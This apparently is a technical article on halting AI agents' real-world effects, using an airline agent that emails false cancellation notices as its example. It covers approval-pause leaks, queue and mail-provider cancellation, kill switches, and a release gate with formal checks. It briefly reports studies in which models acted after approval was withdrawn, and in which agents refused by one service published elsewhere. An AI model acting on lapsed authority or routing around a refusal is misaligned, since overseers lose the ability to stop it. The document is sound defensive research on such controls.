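The scripted tests don't show how often a real model requests a combination of calls that can leak. Khan gave five models ten invented tasks, 100 times each, and counted the replies that combined an action needing approval with at least one harmless lookup. In runs where the model requested the action, GPT-4o produced the combination 14% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% of the time. The rates varied widely by task. GPT-4o's rate was 75% on a cleanup task and zero on a transfer task, while Claude's rate on the transfer task was 34%.

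Khan then picked three tasks that tended to produce the combination and connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow. The consequential action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs, or 18%. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26, while a DeepSeek model had none. With GPT-4o, the action also went ahead during the pause in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

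Whenever a model combined the calls, the action leaked. The design made this almost automatic, because the test workflow put the approval check and the consequential action on separate branches of the same step. In the random workflows, LangGraph held every action that came after the check on the same path. The 18% therefore measures how often these models combined calls on tasks chosen to encourage this, in a workflow where any combination would leak.

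Results were very different on tasks written by other researchers. Khan recorded 431 turns in which GPT-4o or Claude called tools in τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. In 71 batches of calls, the model requested an action that would need approval, and none of those batches also included a harmless lookup. The models tended to look up several things at once and then act one step at a time. Claude never put two or more consequential actions in the same batch, but GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 batches, which is arguably worse than combining an action with a lookup.

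The leak may well be rare in ordinary customer service, and 18% is not a sound estimate of how often it happens. The risk is higher for tasks that involve two separate actions. Khan tried five of these, including releasing software and notifying a team, and GPT-4o called for both actions at once in all 500 runs. Messaging agents are likely to get many such tasks, because they often have to do something and tell someone about it. Even in τ-bench, the reference solutions to 15 of the 50 airline tasks and 45 of the 115 retail tasks include at least two consequential actions.

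These models are also old (GPT-4o dates from 2024), and newer ones may combine calls more or less often. The provider can matter too. Llama 3.3 70B almost never combined calls when Khan used it through one provider, but through another it did so in 8% of the runs that called for the action, and in 90% on the cleanup task. An airline would have to test its own model and provider on its own tasks. The framework results do not depend on the model, but they come from mid-2026 releases, and later versions may have fixed the problem.

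Khan found 13 public bug reports from users of LangGraph, LangGraph.js and LlamaIndex: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. In one report, part of a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after the run was cancelled, as in Khan's test. None of the five approval reports describes an action going ahead while somebody was deciding. Users may not notice when this happens, so the reports confirm that some of these failures occur in real use but don't show how common they are.

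### What durable execution fixes

A common suggestion is to run the agent on a durable-execution platform, which keeps a permanent history of a program's completed steps. After a crash, the platform reruns the program but takes the results of finished steps from the history instead of repeating them. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, a widely used platform of this kind, using a local test server.

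Temporal avoided the problem of repeated emails in Khan's test, where it had recorded the action as complete. Khan let the action finish, shut down the worker program during the approval wait, delivered the decision, and started a new worker that had to rebuild the run from its history. The new worker did not repeat the action. If a worker crashes after the provider accepts an email but before Temporal records the send, the history does not show whether the email went out. Khan limited each action to one attempt, so the tests do not show what Temporal's automatic retries would do in that case.

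The sibling leak remained, meaning that an action on one branch still went ahead while another branch waited for approval, and a later rejection could not undo it. Khan does not count this as a broken expectation, because Temporal's documentation never suggests that waiting on one branch pauses the others, but the passenger would still get the email.

Cancelling a running action in Temporal worked only if the action sent regular signals, called heartbeats, because Temporal delivers cancellations in its replies. An action that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did not take effect. The same action without heartbeats finished after the caller had seen the run cancelled. An action that exceeded its time limit still took effect, and Temporal's log recorded the completion of an action that had already timed out.

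An airline that moved its agent to Temporal would be less likely to send the same email twice after a restart. But a stop order would reach emails already in progress only if the airline's developers also added heartbeats to the email tool and made the tool check for cancellation immediately before handing each message to the provider.

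## Messages waiting in job queues, scheduled sends and mail servers

When the stop order takes effect, the airline's agent has composed 1,250 emails, and 350 of them have not yet reached the mail provider. The job queue holds 340 of these, and the workers have picked up the other 10. If the order halts only the agent, the workers send all 350 in about 49 seconds.

Developers run the workers separately from the agent, with their own credentials for the mail provider, so that queued messages still go out if the agent crashes. Halting the agent therefore doesn't stop the workers, which can't distinguish a halted agent from one that has crashed or finished its list. Much of the software that handles the messages after the workers also treats an interruption as a fault and tries again.

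### Killing a worker may only delay its message

An operator who realises that the workers are still sending might kill them too. The queue's rules for unfinished jobs then determine what happens to the 10 emails those workers are holding. Amazon SQS, a queue service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), keeps a message in the queue after a worker receives it, but hides it from other workers for a period called the visibility timeout. The worker has to delete the message after processing it, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*. Otherwise the message becomes visible again when the timeout ends, and any worker can take it.

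With the default timeout of 30 seconds, one of the airline's emails could go out like this:

1. At 124 seconds, worker A receives the email, and SQS hides it until 154 seconds.
2. At 125 seconds, the operator kills worker A before it has contacted the mail provider.
3. For the next 29 seconds, the email stays in the queue, but no worker can see it.
4. At 154 seconds, the email becomes visible. Worker B, which the operator missed or which restarted automatically, takes it and sends it.

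Killing worker A delayed the email by about half a minute. If worker A had already handed the email to the provider but not yet deleted it from the queue, worker B would send a second copy. An idempotency key may prevent that duplicate, but it won't stop worker B from sending an email that hasn't gone out yet.

In a more orderly shutdown, a worker can return the message even sooner by setting its timeout to zero, and SQS then makes it available to other workers immediately. Developers can also extend the timeout, up to 12 hours from when the worker received the message. An operator might then find nothing waiting in the queue an hour after the incident and restart the workers, and a false notice could reappear and go out that evening. AWS counts messages that workers have received but not deleted as "in flight", so the operator needs to check that number as well as the number waiting. For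 the airline at 125 seconds, 10 messages are in flight and 340 are waiting.

Deleting the messages is more reliable than killing the workers, but it can also fail. SQS stores copies of each message on several servers, and if one is unavailable during the deletion, a worker may later receive its copy, according to AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery*. AWS says this is rare and advises developers to make sure that processing a message twice does no harm. But after a stop order, processing a false notice even once does harm, so the workers also need a check just before they send.

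### Revoking tasks in Celery

Celery, a task queue for Python programs, has a "revoke" command for cancelling tasks. According to Celery's *Workers Guide* for version 5.6, the command goes to all the workers, and each adds the task's ID to a list. Workers skip any listed task they receive later, but a worker that has already started the task finishes it. Revoking all 350 of the airline's remaining tasks would therefore block the 340 in the queue but not the 10 that the workers had started.

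The command has a "terminate" option for tasks that are already running. It kills the process running the task, but that process may have started a different task by the time the signal arrives. Celery's developers intend the option as a last resort for administrators with a stuck task and tell programmers never to call it from code, so an automatic kill switch shouldn't use it.

Revoking also works only if the airline has prepared for it. The operator needs the ID of every task, unless the developers have stamped each task with a label, such as the agent's run number. With labels, one command can revoke every task that shares a label. The workers keep the lists of revoked tasks and labels in memory, so if they all restart, the lists disappear and any revoked task still in the queue can run. Developers can save the list of individual tasks to a file, but revocations by label do not survive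 a restart.

Celery can hold its tasks in several systems, including Amazon SQS, but its revoke command works only with RabbitMQ and Redis.

Operators also can't easily confirm that revoking a task has worked. Since version 5.6, Celery has marked a task as revoked as soon as someone gives the command, whereas earlier versions waited until a worker tried to process it. The change prevents cancelled tasks from appearing as "pending" indefinitely, but the label no longer shows that a worker skipped the task. Workers can reply to commands, but Celery has no central record of how many workers exist, so an operator can't tell from the replies whether every worker received the command.

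The operator could shut down the workers instead. In what Celery calls a warm shutdown, each worker finishes its current tasks before stopping, so the airline's 10 emails still go out. Killing the workers normally loses those tasks, which is what the operator wants here. But developers can tell Celery to acknowledge a task only after finishing it, so that a crash does not lose any emails. With that setting, the queue can give an unfinished task to another worker, as SQS does.

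### Cancelling at the mail provider

The airline depends on the provider's cancellation rules for the 900 emails past their release point. SendGrid, a mail provider owned by Twilio, has different rules for scheduled emails and for those it sends immediately.

SendGrid lets customers schedule emails in advance. To be able to cancel a group of scheduled emails, developers first create a batch ID and attach it to each email they submit, as Twilio's *Canceling a scheduled send* explains. According to Twilio's *Cancel scheduled sends*, customers must cancel or pause a batch at least 10 minutes before the send time. Cancelled emails stay in SendGrid's queue until their send time, when SendGrid discards them. SendGrid keeps paused emails beyond their send time and delivers them if the customer resumes the batch, but discards them as expired after 72 hours.

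Because of the cancellation deadline, a short delay isn't reliable protection. If the airline's agent had scheduled each notice for five minutes after composing it, the deadline would have passed before anyone saw a problem. The operator could still have tried to cancel, but Twilio's *Delete a cancellation or pause from a scheduled send* describes cancellations after the deadline as "not guaranteed".

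SendGrid also limits how many batches a customer can cancel or pause at one time. Twilio's documentation gives the limit as 10 in some places and 100 in another. An agent that created a separate batch for each passenger would far exceed both limits. Using one batch ID for the whole run would require only one cancellation.

A SendGrid customer can undo a cancellation by deleting it. Cancelled emails remain in the queue until their send time, so an agent that still has access to the account might be able to restore them. The operator should block the agent's access as well as cancel the batch.

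For emails that SendGrid sends immediately, as in the airline's case, Twilio's *Stopping an in-progress send* describes two options. The first is to change the API key, the secret code that a program uses to log in. This could keep most of the remaining 350 emails from reaching SendGrid if the operator changes the key that the workers use, not one that only the agent uses. Twilio recommends this only as a last resort and doesn't guarantee that it will stop every email.

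Changing the key also leaves the emails in the airline's own queue. If the workers fail to log in and do not delete their messages, a queue such as SQS will keep redelivering those messages. The workers would then send the false notices once they had the new key, unless someone had deleted the notices first.

The other option is to contact SendGrid's support staff, who can delete emails that SendGrid has accepted but not yet delivered. Twilio warns that SendGrid usually has only a "very small window" between accepting an email and trying to deliver it. Most of the airline's 900 emails would probably be sent before anyone at SendGrid read the request, although some might still be waiting if a backlog had built up.

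SendGrid's separate tool for marketing campaigns has a cancel button. Twilio's screenshot of a cancelled campaign shows the status "Canceled" next to a delivery rate of 100%. That rate may cover only the emails sent before the cancellation, but an operator who saw "Canceled" could easily assume that nobody had received anything.

Action Network is a platform that campaign groups use for mass emails. Its *Stopping an email mid send* describes a button that stops an email immediately, and warns that some copies will already have gone out. In its example, a sender notices a mistake after 100 of 1,000 emails, fixes it and sends the new version to the other 900 people. The first 100 people still have the version with the mistake, so the sender would need to write to them separately.

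Amazon SES, AWS's email service, lets customers pause all of an account's sending in one region (a geographical area where AWS runs its services), according to AWS's *UpdateAccountSendingEnabled*. An airline that sends from two regions has to pause both. Customers can also pause only the emails that use a particular group of settings, as AWS's *Automatically pausing email sending* explains. If the airline gave its agent's emails their own group of settings, it could stop them without stopping booking confirmations.

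While an account is paused, a program that tries to send an email gets an error message, according to AWS's *Amazon SES email sending errors*, so the pause blocks new emails. AWS's instructions for pausing an account do not make clear what happens to emails that SES has accepted but not yet delivered, so an operator should assume that they will still go out.

AWS designed the pause to protect customers' reputations as senders, and suggests triggering it automatically when too many emails bounce or too many recipients complain. This trigger would be a poor substitute for an operator, because a false cancellation sent to the right address does not bounce, and recipients complain only after they have received it.

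Text messages go through different providers, so a company whose agent sends texts would need to ask its own provider about scheduled and accepted messages.

### Mail servers that keep trying

SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass on email, is designed not to lose messages once a server has accepted them, which also makes them hard to stop. A server that has taken responsibility for a message must not lose it for "frivolous reasons", which Klensin says include a later crash. An operator therefore can't expect to clear a mail server's queue by restarting it.

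If a passenger's mail server is down, the sending server keeps the email and tries again. Klensin recommends generally waiting at least 30 minutes between attempts and continuing to try for at least four or five days. Based on experience, the preferred schedule is two attempts in the first hour and then one every two or three hours, which comes to roughly 30 to 60 attempts before the server gives up.

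A false notice that the provider accepted at 60 seconds could therefore reach a passenger four days later, after the flight has left. A correction that the airline sends in the meantime could arrive first. SMTP has no command for withdrawing an accepted email, and each server along the route has its own queue and schedule of delivery attempts. The IETF has approved a successor to Klensin's standard, but it intentionally makes no changes that would break existing mail systems.

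Some of the 10 emails that the workers are holding may be waiting for the provider's SMTP confirmation. Klensin warns that a sender that gives up too early at this point typically causes duplicates, because the server has already taken responsibility for the message. Killing a worker during this wait can also cause a duplicate, because the provider delivers the email while the airline's queue still treats it as unfinished and offers it to another worker.

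### Idle programs and empty channels

In the 1970s and 1980s, computer scientists worked out how to tell whether a whole system of communicating programs has stopped. They call each running program a process, and they call a link that carries messages from one process to another a channel. The airline's job queue is a channel between the agent and the workers. In *Detecting Termination of Distributed Computations Using Markers*, Misra (1983) defines the system as stopped when every process is idle and no message is in transit.

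Finding every process idle doesn't prove that the system has stopped, because a message can make an idle process active again. The airline's workers might all be between jobs when the operator checks, but the 340 queued emails would soon set them working. Misra's solution is a marker, a special message that travels from process to process. In a ring of processes, the marker signals that the system has stopped only if every process has stayed idle since the marker's previous visit. In other networks, the marker must also travel along every channel to make sure that earlier messages on that channel have arrived.

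If no one intervened, the agent and workers would meet this condition about 49 seconds after the agent halted, because by then they would have sent everything. An operator wants to make them meet it sooner by deleting the queued emails. If the system also includes mail servers that are still retrying, it may take days to stop.

Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) devised a way for the program that starts a piece of work to find out when all of it has ended, even if the work has spread to programs it never contacted. Each program must eventually answer every message it receives with one signal. Let *C* be the number of messages that a program has received but not yet answered, and *D* the number it has sent that others have not yet answered. The program may send a signal only when

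*C* > 1, or *C* = 1 and *D* = 0.

Each program therefore waits until others have answered everything it sent before sending its last signal to the program that first gave it work. Dijkstra and Scholten proved that the starting program's *D* returns to zero only after all the work has ended, and that it always does so within a finite number of steps after that.

The airline's email tool breaks this rule by reporting success as soon as an email enters the queue, so the agent could finish with no unanswered calls while hundreds of emails were still waiting. If the tool waited to report success until a worker had received the provider's answer, the number of unanswered calls would show how many emails the provider had yet to confirm. Misra objects that the method needs as many signals as messages and has to start when the work does. An operator therefore can't switch it on in an emergency.

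These methods detect that a system has stopped, but do not stop it. *Breakpoints and Halting in Distributed Programs* (Miller and Choi, 1988) describes how to halt a program spread across several machines so that programmers can examine it. No command can reach every process at the same instant, so the method sends a halt marker along the channels that carry ordinary messages. When a process receives the marker, it passes it on and halts. Undelivered messages remain in the channels, which is useful for finding a bug, but after an emergency stop, those messages are emails that will go out when someone restarts the workers.

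The basic version of this method fails when messages travel in only one direction, as they do from the airline's agent to its workers. If a worker starts the halt, it has no channel to tell the agent. The agent could put a halt marker in the job queue, but the workers would send all 340 emails before reaching it. Miller and Choi solve this by adding a controlling process with separate channels to and from every other process. Its messages interrupt whatever the other processes are doing. Celery similarly sends its revoke commands through a separate high-priority queue.

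It also matters when an operator checks each part of the system. *Distributed Snapshots* (Chandy and Lamport, 1985) illustrates this with two processes that pass a single token back and forth. An observer who records the sender just before it sends the token, and the channel just after, will count two tokens. An observer who records the channel before the token is sent, and the sender after, will count none.

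The airline could miscount its emails in the same way. Suppose the agent has halted but the workers are still sending. If the operator checks the queue and workers at 125 seconds and the provider's log at 130, they will count 350 emails in the first check and 936 in the second, a total of 1,286, although the agent composed only 1,250. If they check the provider's log at 125 seconds and the queue and workers at 130, they will count 900 and 314, a total of 1,214. The 36 missing emails passed from the workers to the provider between the two checks, so the passengers who received them would be on neither list.

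Chandy and Lamport avoid such errors by sending markers through the channels to separate the messages that belong in the count from later ones. Their method assumes that channels deliver every message in order, which email does not guarantee. The airline can instead check the queue and workers first and the provider's log last. Emails that move from the workers to the provider between these checks will then appear on both lists instead of being missed, and the operator can remove the duplicates by matching message IDs.

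## Blocking new sends with a release gate

The operator could try to block the airline's remaining 350 emails by telling the model to stop, ending a process, revoking a credential, cutting off network access, or checking each email just before a worker hands it over for delivery. Each method leaves a different set of emails unblocked.

### What the model, the credentials and the network leave open

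Newer models respond to notices much better than most of the models Munirathinam tested. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models tasks and told them to make a change only while its approval still held, then withdrew the approval or altered a fact it was based on partway through. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol made the change anyway in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. When a notice came with the result of the preceding step, GPT made the change once and Sonnet never did. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, still made it in 15 runs, and in 12 of those it had requested the preparation and the change together, before any notice could arrive. A notice can't cancel a request the model has already made, and it doesn't reach the airline's workers.

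Ending the agent's process also leaves the workers running. Revoking the credential the workers use does stop them, but a credential can keep working after the operator orders it revoked. Okta, whose software manages logins for companies, has a manual kill switch for agents. An administrator disables the agent's record, its linked application and the server that issues its tokens, which are temporary passes to other systems. The agent then can't obtain new tokens, but existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes those too. A token that lasts an hour would work long enough to send the airline's whole list, which takes under 14 minutes.

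Deleting a key can also be slow to take effect. In *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, Leon (2026) deleted a Google API key in each of ten trials and kept sending requests with it. The keys worked for 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of about 16, because the deletion reached Google's servers at different times. Keys for Google's service accounts stopped working in about five seconds. Google reopened Leon's report in May 2026 as a top-priority bug, so the delay may be shorter now. The workers can send the remaining 350 emails in 49 seconds, so the airline should use a test key to measure the delay at its own provider before relying on revocation.

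Even instant revocation would not stop every email. If the provider checks a worker's key at 124.9 seconds and the operator revokes the key at 125, the provider has already authorised that request and will deliver the email.

MuleSoft's Agent Kill Switch has four scopes, from a single request to a whole company account, so the operator can match the block to the problem. If the airline's agent works through the passenger list in one session, stopping that session would not interrupt its other conversations, while stopping the whole account would also halt agents that confirm bookings. MuleSoft offers a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, and a hard stop, which cuts off traffic at once. The airline would want the hard stop, because a soft stop would let the false notices in progress go out.

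MuleSoft claims that once an operator quarantines an agent, no proxy in the system will carry its traffic. But according to the setup instructions in MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, an administrator has to apply the policy to each model proxy, a gateway that relays an agent's requests to a language model, and the feature works only on gateways that the customer runs. The airline's workers do not need a model, so blocking the agent at those proxies would not stop them. MuleSoft also says a Restore command returns the agent to the exact state it was in before the freeze. The airline's agent could then resume a half-finished list with the mistake uncorrected.

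MintMCP instead puts its switch in a gateway in front of the tools. One setting rejects every tool call the organisation makes through the gateway, and sessions already open fail on their next request. This would block calls to an email tool behind the gateway even if the model kept making them, but it would not stop a call that the gateway has already forwarded.

A firewall change can leave an old connection open. On AWS, changing the rules of a security group, the firewall around a server, does not immediately interrupt the connections it is tracking. According to AWS's *ConnectionTrackingConfiguration*, the firewall by default drops an established connection from its records after 350 idle seconds on most servers of one newer type, and after five idle days on all other servers. A worker that sends all its email over one open connection might never be idle that long, so it could keep sending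 after the rules change.

### Three possible outcomes of a pause

A check just before the provider sees every email at the last moment when the airline can still withhold it. The framework could in principle perform this check itself, but not through its ordinary scheduling of work. Khan's argument that a framework must make actions wait, let some leak or use a separate component rests on two assumptions about how it runs a step:

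- Several branches of the step can run at once, and the effects of each branch happen independently, before the step ends.
- An approval suspends only its own branch, and nobody can answer it until the step has returned control to the program that started it.

For example, cancelling a passenger's booking may need approval while the email announcing the cancellation does not. The email can reach its release point before anyone answers the approval request, because no one can answer until the step ends. Unless something delays the email until the request is answered, it will go out before anyone has approved the cancellation.

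If something does delay the email, it is either the step's own schedule or a component that does not follow that schedule. A schedule can only put work in order, so it has to make every branch with outside effects wait for the approval, and those branches no longer run in parallel. A separate component holds only this email and releases it once there is a decision. A framework therefore cannot have all three of parallel effects, a true pause and enforcement by the step's own schedule.

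A schedule could hold some emails and release others by checking the employee's decision about each one, but it would then already contain the separate component, the gate. Khan accepts that a framework could build one in. Putting the gate outside is an engineering choice that lets a company use the same one with several frameworks without waiting for each to be fixed.

Preventing emails from going out after a cancellation takes the same kind of component. The framework can no longer control the thread that is still running, so sending the email must require a permission that the thread cannot grant itself.

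### How SoundGate decides

SoundGate is the release gate that Khan built, a small program separate from the agent. A tool submits each effect to it and acts only if the answer is "release". The submission has three parts:

(*run*, *key*, *needs approval*)

The key is an idempotency key, and the last part states whether a person must approve the effect. The gate keeps a set of cancelled runs, a set of released effects, a set of rejected effects, and a list of pending effects that await a decision. It identifies each effect by its run and key together, and checks a submission in this order:

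1. If the run is in the cancelled set, refuse.
2. If this run and key are in the released set, refuse as a duplicate.
3. If they are in the rejected set, refuse.
4. If the effect needs approval, put it on the pending list and hold it.
5. Otherwise, add it to the released set and answer "release".

The order of the checks matters. If the approval check came first, a late email from a cancelled run would join the pending list, where it could distract an employee who had no reason to see it. A duplicate of an email already sent would also join the list, and the employee might approve it.

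When a person approves or rejects a pending effect, the gate takes it off the list. The gate releases the effect only if the person approved it and nobody has cancelled the run. A rejected effect stays rejected even if the tool submits it again. A hold suspends only one effect, so the agent can keep looking up bookings while an email waits.

To cancel a run, the gate adds it to the cancelled set and drops any of its effects that are still pending. The gate does not interrupt the agent, the workers or their threads, which may go on computing, but it rejects every later submission from that run at the first check. This block on later submissions is the fence, and it has no time limit. The gate handles one command at a time, so every submission comes either before the cancellation or after it.

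#### Two of the airline's emails

Suppose the airline's workers submit every email to the gate, and the agent's run is number 41. At 69 seconds, a worker submits the notice for passenger 500 as (41, notice-500, no). Run 41 has not been cancelled, the gate has not already released or rejected this notice, and the notice needs no approval, so the gate adds it to the released set and returns "release". The worker hands the email to the provider, and the email passes its release point.

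Another worker takes the notice for passenger 905 from the queue at 124 seconds. The operator's cancellation reaches the gate at 125 seconds. The operator also shuts down the workers, but one thread survives and submits (41, notice-905, no) at 131 seconds, which the first check refuses. If the job queue then offers the same message to a new worker at 154 seconds, as Amazon SQS might, the gate refuses it again. Killing a worker only delayed its email, but the fence blocks the email however often the queue retries it.

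This works only if each message keeps its run number as it passes through the job queue. If the workers submitted emails under their own run numbers, cancelling run 41 would not block them. The cancellation also has to survive a crash. In its durable mode, SoundGate writes each change to a log on disk before it responds. After a restart, it reads the log before accepting new submissions, so the cancellation is still in effect, whereas a restart can erase Celery's list of revoked tasks.

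### Choosing keys

A key has to stay the same across retries but differ between separate actions, and Khan describes three ways to choose one. A developer can name the action, for example "refund" followed by the order number. The tool can compute a short code, called a hash, from the details of the call. Or it can use the identifier that the framework assigned to the call, if that identifier stays the same when the framework reruns the step.

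If each attempt gets a new key, the gate can't detect duplicates. If the framework resends an approved email when it resumes, the gate would treat it as new, and an employee would have to review it again if it needs approval. The fence still works because it depends only on the run.

Reusing one key for different emails causes the opposite problem. If the airline gave every notice the key "cancellation-notice", the gate would release the first and block the other 5,999 as duplicates. The failure would be visible, and Khan considers it the safer kind, but almost none of the 600 passengers whose flights really are cancelled would be told.

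Hashing is riskier when a language model writes the email. If the framework repeats a step, it reuses the same text, so the hash matches. But a model asked to try again may change a few words, and the gate would then treat the result as a new email. A key made from the passenger, the flight and the type of notice avoids this.

Even with good keys, an email can go unsent or be sent twice. The gate records an email as released before the worker sends it, so if the worker crashes in between, the gate blocks the next attempt as a duplicate and the passenger never gets the email. The same key can also be used again in a different run. This keeps unrelated jobs from blocking each other, but the gate won't detect when a new run repeats a notice.

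### Every send has to pass through the gate

SoundGate's guarantees hold only if every send passes through it, which security engineers call complete mediation. In Python, the code that submits an effect and waits for the answer takes 22 lines, and Khan added it to the tools without changing the frameworks. Finding every tool that can send something is harder. If a developer forgets one, its emails go out with no warning. Khan supplies a program that searches for such omissions, but it can miss calls that the code builds while running and calls inside third-party libraries.

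A refused agent may also look for another route. In one of Santos-Grueiro's experiments, agents fixed a software bug and tried to publish the result after their permission had silently lapsed. The receiving service refused them, and in 11 of 12 runs with GPT, Claude Fable 5 and Sonnet, they published instead to a second destination, which their instructions allowed as a fallback. An airline agent told to text passengers when email fails could likewise send a text after the gate refuses an email, so the gate has to cover texts too.

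If someone forgets to route a tool through the gate, network rules can make its sends fail with an error instead of going out unnoticed. Khan demonstrated two methods on Linux. One runs the tool in an isolated network that contains only the gate, so any attempt to reach the outside fails with a "network is unreachable" error. The other attaches small programs to the Linux kernel that refuse connections from the tool to any address except the gate's. In both tests, the tool could still submit effects to the gate, but an attempt to bypass it failed.

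A tool confined this way can't contact the mail provider even after a release, so the airline would need a separate sender outside the barrier to pass on released emails. It could give the provider's key to that sender alone. The rules also have to be in place before the tool starts, because adding them during an emergency could leave an existing connection open, as with AWS's security groups.

Network rules do not stop a tool from writing an email to a shared folder from which another program sends it, or from passing it to a mail program on the same machine. Khan tested further restrictions that blocked file writes, local connections between programs, and shared memory. These restrictions stopped all three routes, each of which worked without them.

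### Test results and formal checking

In 1,200 live-model runs, 215 actions had gone ahead during an approval pause. When Khan repeated the runs with every action sent through the gate, none did. Scripted tests on all six frameworks covered cancellation. In these tests, a thread or other unfinished task kept running after the cancellation, and the gate blocked its late action every time. The gate also worked with Temporal.

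A gate that refused everything would also pass these tests, so Khan checked whether this one interfered with legitimate work. GPT-4o handled the same 20 customer-service conversations for a simulated shop with and without the gate. The gate released all 20 changes submitted to it, adding a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each and at most 3.3, in conversations that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. Scores differed in eight conversations and were higher with the gate in three of them, which Khan attributes to randomness in the models. Twenty conversations are too few to rule out a small effect on success. The measured delay also excludes the time a person would take to approve a change, because the tests approved every change instantly.

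Saving each decision to disk is slower, at about 10 milliseconds, but the gate still handled 124 submissions a second from a single client, more than the 7.2 a second that the airline's workers send.

Khan went beyond ordinary tests for one part of the system, the logic that decides what to release. A proof tool showed that a mathematical model of this logic never releases a rejected effect, an effect from a cancelled run or the same effect twice, and that it holds every effect that needs approval until someone approves it. A second tool tried every order of commands for up to four runs and three keys, covering almost 75 million distinct states, and found no violation. A further proof showed that the central rules hold for any number of runs and keys.

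These results apply to the model, not the program that runs. To check that the two match, Khan fed the same 12 million random commands to both and found no differences. Another tool examined the real code with two threads competing for the gate. These checks are strong evidence, but not proof, that the program follows the model.

The work also exposed two bugs. In the first, a tool could get a held effect released by resubmitting it and marking it as not needing approval, and a later approval would release it again. In the second, a late rejection left an effect recorded as both released and rejected, so an operator could have concluded that an email was blocked when it had gone out.

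The proofs assume that the operating system, the disk and the programming language's standard library work correctly. They don't cover whether the airline has routed every tool through the gate, whether a held email ever gets a decision, or whether the person reviewing it decides well. If the gate fails, tools must treat the lack of a response as a refusal, so an outage would also hold up the airline's legitimate email.

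### The gap between release and send

A worker can get permission to send an email just before the fence closes and send it just after. Suppose a worker receives "release" at 124.9 seconds and then freezes for six seconds because its machine is overloaded. The operator cancels the run at 125. At 130.9 the worker resumes and sends the email, because it already has permission. Khan acknowledges that the gate can't take back an effect it has already released. The fence therefore guarantees that a run gets no new permissions after the stop, which is slightly weaker than the requirement that nothing further happens once the caller has seen the cancellation.

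In the airline's case, the workers hold 10 emails at 125 seconds, so if each worker checks for permission only when it is ready to send, at most 10 emails can still go out through the gap. Another 36 left during the five-second delay, so at most 46 go out after the stop order, compared with 386 if the order reaches only the agent.

A second check in the worker would shorten the gap but not close it, because the worker could also freeze after that check. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes the same problem with locks, which are meant to let only one program at a time change a file. Even if the lock service works perfectly, a program can obtain the lock, pause so long that it loses the lock, and then write to the file.

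The usual remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a new client gets the lock. In an example from Hazelcast, which makes software for storing shared data, one client gets a lock with token 1, then pauses for so long that it loses the lock. A second client gets the lock and passes its higher token to the service they both use. When the first client resumes and tries to write, the service rejects the write because token 1 is lower than the token it has already seen. Because the service checks the token, the protection works however long the first client was paused.

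After a stop order, no second agent arrives with a higher number, so something else has to invalidate the old number at the receiver. *From Evidence to Effect* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a receiver that keeps a current authority token and compares it with the token on each request. The receiver compares the tokens and accepts the request in one indivisible operation, so no pause can come between the two steps. If the airline's provider worked this way, it might hold the number 7 for run 41, and each email would carry a 7. The stop order would change the provider's number to 8, and the provider would refuse the frozen worker's email when it arrived. Emails that the provider accepted before the change would still go out.

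A number is safer than an on/off switch. Suppose the airline stops sending, corrects the list and allows sending again ten minutes later. If the system then processes an old email, the email would pass a check of whether sending is currently allowed but fail a check of its number. When Li and colleagues removed this kind of number from their system in one experiment, 6 of 120 test cases produced an effect that should have been blocked. In all six, someone had withdrawn permission and granted it again.

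The same receiver would help with sends marked "outcome unknown", because it accepts at most one effect per key and lets the sender look up a key afterwards. If it has a record of the effect, it returns the receipt. If it confirms that there is none, the sender may try again only after checking that it still has permission.

Santos-Grueiro offers an alternative for cases in which one service grants permission and another receives the request. The first issues a reservation that covers one exact effect, works once and expires. If the reservation lasts *τ* seconds and each service's clock is within *ε* seconds of the true time, the receiver will accept it for at most

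*τ* + 2*ε*

seconds after it was issued. With a two-second reservation and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the limit is 2.2 seconds, so the worker that froze for six would find its reservation expired. But a stop order does not cancel a reservation that is still valid, and a very short one would block legitimate email whenever the provider was slow.

All of these methods need the receiver's cooperation, which ordinary mail servers don't provide. SMTP has no authority number for a server to compare, no way for the airline to update one, and no command for looking up an email by its key. Li and colleagues explicitly require this cooperation, and note that a check by the sender can't determine whether a revocation came before or after a write on another system. The closest equivalent at most mail providers is the API key, which they check when a request arrives. If the airline used a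 separate key for this agent's notices, it could revoke that key to block them without blocking its other email, but the block would take effect only once the provider stopped accepting the key.

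## Holding irreversible messages before release

When the airline's operator gave the stop order, the mail provider had already accepted 864 emails, and no gate could block those. The order would have stopped more of them if the airline had held each email before release until the rest of the agent's task succeeded, until an employee approved it, or for a few minutes.

### Which actions can wait

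Atomix, the system that separates running a tool from making its effect final, holds some actions and runs others at once. Mohammadi and colleagues sort effects by whether a later action can reverse them and whether the software can postpone them:

- A reversible effect, such as a refundable booking, happens as soon as the agent calls the tool. If the task fails, Atomix runs a compensation, such as a cancellation.
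- A bufferable effect, such as a write to a local file, waits in a private staging area. Atomix applies it if the task succeeds and discards it otherwise.
- An irreversible-gated effect, such as an email or a bank transfer, also waits. Atomix holds the call itself, so the email tool does not run until the task has succeeded.

An optional fourth class covers services, such as some payment systems, that recognise idempotency keys. Atomix runs those calls at once too.

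The holiday-booking agent uses two of these classes. It reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, and emails the customer a confirmation. Atomix makes the reservations immediately and returns the companies' replies to the agent. When the agent calls the email tool, Atomix holds the call and reports to the agent that the email is queued. If everything succeeds, Atomix finalizes the reservations and sends the email. If the flight reservation fails, Atomix cancels the other reservations in reverse order and discards the unsent email.

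### When a held email may leave

Actions that must succeed or fail together form a transaction. Atomix can't send the email as soon as the last reservation succeeds, because the agent might still add another step that fails. The software running the agent must first seal the transaction, which closes it to new actions. It does this once every call in the transaction has returned, been recorded or been cancelled. If another action arrives after that, Atomix aborts the whole transaction.

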